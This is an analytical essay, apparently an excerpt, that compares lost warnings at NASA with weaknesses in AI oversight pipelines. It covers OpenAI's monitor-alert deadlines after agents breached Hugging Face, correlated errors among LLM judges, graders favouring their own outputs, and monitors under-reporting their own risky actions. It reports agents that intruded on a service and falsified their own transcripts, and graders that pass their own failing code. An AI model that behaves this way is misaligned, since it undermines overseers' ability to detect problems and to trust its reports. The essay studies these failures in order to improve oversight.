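OpenAI has since set deadlines for responding to its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, a run could continue for about an hour after detection.

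CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI, people have to decide whether to pause. The company was still developing a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

On 27 June, the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. The rule now requires them to have evidence that an alert is false before they continue. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden before the Challenger launch.

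The rule might not have worked for any of the three warnings before the breach. In May, people noticed the behaviour, so there may have been no alert to start the deadline. OpenAI says its planned escalation procedure will also cover misbehaviour that employees notice, but it does not mention a deadline for those cases. The alert of 27 June came from a cybersecurity tool, and OpenAI describes the deadline only for its chain-of-thought monitors. Had the rule applied, the responders should have paused the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real, but they might have called the alert false once they had traced it to a hacking test. On 5 July, staff did shut down the affected service, but they made the mistake of resuming testing before they understood what had happened. A deadline for pausing would not have helped with that, although OpenAI also plans to specify who can approve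 a restart.

OpenAI's evidence for the new monitoring is a retrospective test. The company says the current system would have detected the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, since no such monitors were running on these tests in July. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour for its review of the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the retrospective test shows how well it detects a known incident, and it may do worse on an unfamiliar one. The test also covers only whether the security team would have been paged, not how it would have responded. On 27 June, an alert did reach the right people, who investigated it and let the run continue.

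OpenAI does not give the system's false-alarm rate, although the rule depends on it. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents. In a hypothetical launch of 50,000, a monitor that wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000 as severe would produce 50 false alerts, and staff would have half an hour to resolve each one. They would then have to pause a lot of legitimate research or get used to dismissing alerts quickly.

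## Where the comparison between human organisations and AI pipelines fails

Warnings failed to reach the people who needed them before the Hugging Face breach, as they had at NASA, but the investigators had very different evidence to work with. The agents left more than a thousand transcripts that people could still read weeks later. The Rogers Commission had to rely on participants' memories of the half-hour when Thiokol's managers were off the call before the Challenger launch.

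Some of the features that explain distortion in human organisations carry over to language models that summarise and review, and others do not.

| Feature of human organisations | Does it hold for models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers can't get back to the source | Often not | Developers can store every transcript |
| Readers have little time | Partly | Models read faster but still miss omissions |
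| Reviewers have evidence of their own | Rarely | Graders usually read the same transcript |
| Reviewers protect careers and customers | Not directly | Training can still reward agreeable text |
| Nobody can replay a decision | No | Developers can rerun a stage with one change |
| The thing under review has no part in the report | Not always | The tested model may also be the grader |
| People make the final decision | Usually | Most pipelines report to a company |

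### Records that someone has to reopen

If a company stores everything its models read and write, it can still retrieve a fact that a summary omits. A model can also reread the material cheaply. At the price Fox and colleagues reported for their best single-call check, checking 1,000 clinical notes would cost about $46. A person who spent fifteen minutes on each note would need 250 hours.

Human organisations and AI pipelines can both keep the source, but a developer can have a model reread it routinely, without waiting for a reason. The 18-page review of the cold shuttle flight in 1985 survived, and Level I could presumably have asked for it, but had no reason to think it contained anything that the one-page version lacked. The developer still has to choose to have the source reread, and the record has to be accurate and intact. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and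 the company erased their first message board when it rebuilt the service.

A stored text is also less useful when it no longer names who wrote each part. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested this on records of several AI agents failing at a task together. Three existing methods identified the agent responsible in 35 to 54% of cases when the names were present, and in at most 4% when they were missing. The drop is partly built into the test, since a method can hardly name an agent that the text no longer names.

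The proposed remedy gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys can then work out which one best fits each passage. This raised accuracy on the records without names to 21 to 25%. It helped much less with finding the step where things went wrong, which the methods identified in 3 to 10% of cases without the keys and 4 to 15% with them. Heavy rewriting, such as summarising, also weakens the signal. Keeping an ordinary label on each passage is simpler and works better, as long as nobody removes it.

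### How many reviewers a panel of models is worth

In the cascade model, each reviewer has some information the others lack. Graders of an AI test usually don't, because they all read the same transcript. Hiding their verdicts from one another stops them from copying, but they can still misread the transcript in the same way.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of reviewers. If n reviewers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

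n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, that is n, and with perfect correlation, it is 1. The figure describes how much independent information the votes contain. It does not predict how often the majority will be right.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language problems, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer to each problem was the one most common among the 100 people who had answered it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses.

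| Panel | Judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| People (Kohli) | 10 | 4.0–5.8 |

The three leading models were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their error correlation was 0.56. If additional judges' errors were equally correlated, even a very large panel would be equivalent to no more than about 1.8 independent judges (1/0.56).

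Unanimity among models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. On one of Kohli's sets, all nine models agreed on 319 problems and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on roughly 0.02% of the problems they agreed on. The majority answer was correct on 72.0% of the whole set, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%.

Other studies have counted how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a figure of 87%. A majority vote of its 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.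 The best single model got 90.5% right.

These raw figures overstate what models have in common, because some wrong answers would tempt anyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this across 38 models and ten groups of tests and found that models still shared more errors than chance would explain. Choosing graders from different companies did not guarantee independence. The difference between models' raw text was a better guide, measured by how little space was saved by compressing two models' answers together rather than separately. The most different pairs shared about half as many excess errors as the most similar ones. This relationship was modest and comes from test questions, so it may not hold for grading transcripts.

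Both Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that stronger models share more errors, but the reason is unclear. Hossain and colleagues tested whether preference training was responsible by applying it to three small models. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But the training was very short, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training of commercial models.

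People are not independent either. In Kohli's comparison, ten people were equivalent to only four to six independent ones, and even that probably overstates how independent people in an organisation are. Kohli drew each set of ten answers at random from the hundred on record, which removes the effect of habits that particular people share. Ten engineers who trained together and work for the same manager would probably be equivalent to fewer.

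A developer can make a panel more independent by adding weaker models, but this may not improve its verdicts. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just three leading models from different companies.

### Graders that favour their own family

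Shared errors matter more when the grader is related to the model under test. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with authorship hidden. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. This measure doesn't count a model as biased simply for writing better answers, because all the models rank the same text.

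All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the weakest model, Qwen 3.8 27B. This measure understates the bias of strong models, because their answers have little room to rise. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers in second place on average, so it could not have raised them by much more than one place, and it raised them by 0.97.

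The doctors haven't finished reviewing these answers, so the study can't yet show whether the authors or the other judges were closer to the truth, or how many bad answers the bias let through.

Models' preference for their own text extends to text from other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models and never let a model judge its own text. Each family's answers still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges.

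Clear criteria do not remove a model's bias towards its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models to judge whether programs would pass particular tests, and a computer could check the answers. Eight of the twelve were significantly more likely to judge failing code as passing if they had written it themselves. GPT-5 made this mistake at 20 times the rate for its own code as for unrelated models' code, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. On tests of following instructions, only two of the twelve models showed a significant bias.

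Some of this apparent self-preference is probably shared error. A programmer who misreads a task may approve their own wrong code because they misread the task again while checking it, not because they favour their own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) partly supports this explanation. Controlling for each judge's ability almost eliminated measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a broad test of knowledge.

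### When the tested system helps write the report

Thiokol had a conflict of interest because it certified its own boosters, but people did the certifying. In an AI pipeline, the system under review can also be a reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to analyse the Hugging Face attack, in which it had taken part. The model's large bias in the medical study is a reason for concern, though ranking answers to doctors is a different task from describing an attack.

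Using an older or weaker grader creates another problem. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrates models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it would have got wrong itself. The model best able to follow a new system's work may therefore be the new system itself.

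How the developer presents the work also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models monitoring AI agents reported risky actions less often when an action appeared earlier in the same conversation as something the monitor itself had done. Just telling a monitor that the action came from the same model did not have this effect. A developer can therefore avoid some of the bias by showing the action to a copy of the model in a new conversation, but the copy will still have the original's blind spots.

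### Motives and training

A model has no job or contract to lose, so it is never in the position of Robert Lund, who had to choose between his engineers' advice and a customer's wishes. Training can still push a model towards telling people what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports that five AI assistants tended to do this, and that raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers train models on such ratings, which can produce sycophantic behaviour like that of the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew.

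These measurements only cover how models answer users. We can reasonably infer that the same training leads a model to soften a test report for the developer who reads it, but a preference for confident text alone would not explain why retelling also toned down the boldest claims about sweeteners.

Self-preference is also poor evidence of anything like loyalty. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. If the judges had been protecting their own work, the bias should have grown. Familiarity is a better explanation. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as other text. Adjusting for this shrank the family effect by 61%, though that does not prove that familiarity caused it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias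 in LLM Judges* (2026) describes the question as contested, partly because models that are better at recognising their own text also favour it more.

The remedy depends on the cause of the distortion. Protecting an engineer from retaliation may be enough to get a warning passed on. If a model leaves out the warning, the developer has to change the model's training, its instructions or the choice of grader.

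### Running the same stage again

A developer can give a model the same transcript twice and change one thing, whereas NASA could not repeat the call of 27 January 1986 with Mulloy silent to see whether Thiokol would have held firm. Kohli reran all nine judges with a reworded prompt, with the possible answers in reverse order, and with more randomness in the output. Each time, the panel gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. That fell to 1.9 when the judges reasoned step by step before answering, because their errors became more alike.

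Reruns can also expose a fault that a manager who saw only one verdict would have no reason to suspect. Awuni and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. The judge picked a different winner when the order changed in 55% of cases, and in 79% for one family. A judge choosing at random would do so half the time, so a higher rate means that position systematically affected the verdicts.

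A rerun tests only the changes the developer thinks to make, and the test conditions may differ from real use. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often test monitors on fixed examples, which can make the monitors look more reliable than they are when judging their own actions.

### People at the end of the pipeline

Most AI pipelines still end with people in an organisation, so the failures of human organisations remain. Better summaries or graders might not have stopped the GPT-4o release or the agents' run on 27 June 2026, because the staff involved had already seen the warning signs.

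This reply is convincing for decisions about releasing or pausing a model, but it applies less well where no person looks at the verdicts. Hossain and colleagues describe developers who keep a training example only if enough model judges agree on it. An error that the judges share can then enter the next model without any person seeing it.

The human and machine failures can also combine. A manager who gets three favourable verdicts from three companies' models can reasonably count them as three opinions. To find out that they are worth only 1.4 independent opinions, someone needs a set of cases with known answers and the time to compare the models on them. Without that comparison, the manager is in much the same position as a director who counts twenty signatures from a cascade as twenty separate judgements.

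### Disasters chosen because they happened

People studied the shuttle losses and the Iraq intelligence because they ended badly. The inquiries can show where a warning about a real danger was lost, but not how often organisations lose warnings or how much difference the loss usually makes.

Suppose organisations make 1,000 risky decisions and ten end in disaster. An inquiry finds that a warning was lost in nine of those ten cases. At least two very different situations could produce this result.

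| | Lost warnings are dangerous | Lost warnings make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a lost warning | 300 | 900 |
| Disasters among them | 9 (3%) | 9 (1%) |
| Other decisions | 700 | 100 |
| Disasters among them | 1 (0.14%) | 1 (1%) |

In the first situation, a lost warning makes disaster 21 times as likely. In the second, organisations lose warnings nearly all the time, and losing one makes disaster no more likely. The inquiry can't tell the two apart because it never examines the 990 decisions that turned out well. NASA's managers made the same mistake when they compared temperatures only for flights that had O-ring damage.

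A single case can still be informative when investigators know the physical cause. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned that the O-rings might fail in the cold, and they did. This is good evidence that losing the warning mattered, but it does not show how often lost warnings matter.

The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach also drew attention because they went wrong, so they give no base rate either. But an AI developer could obtain one for its own pipeline. It could take a random sample of tests that led to no incident and count how often a serious finding in the transcripts was missing from the reports. NASA could not have done this for its spoken briefings unless someone had recorded them.
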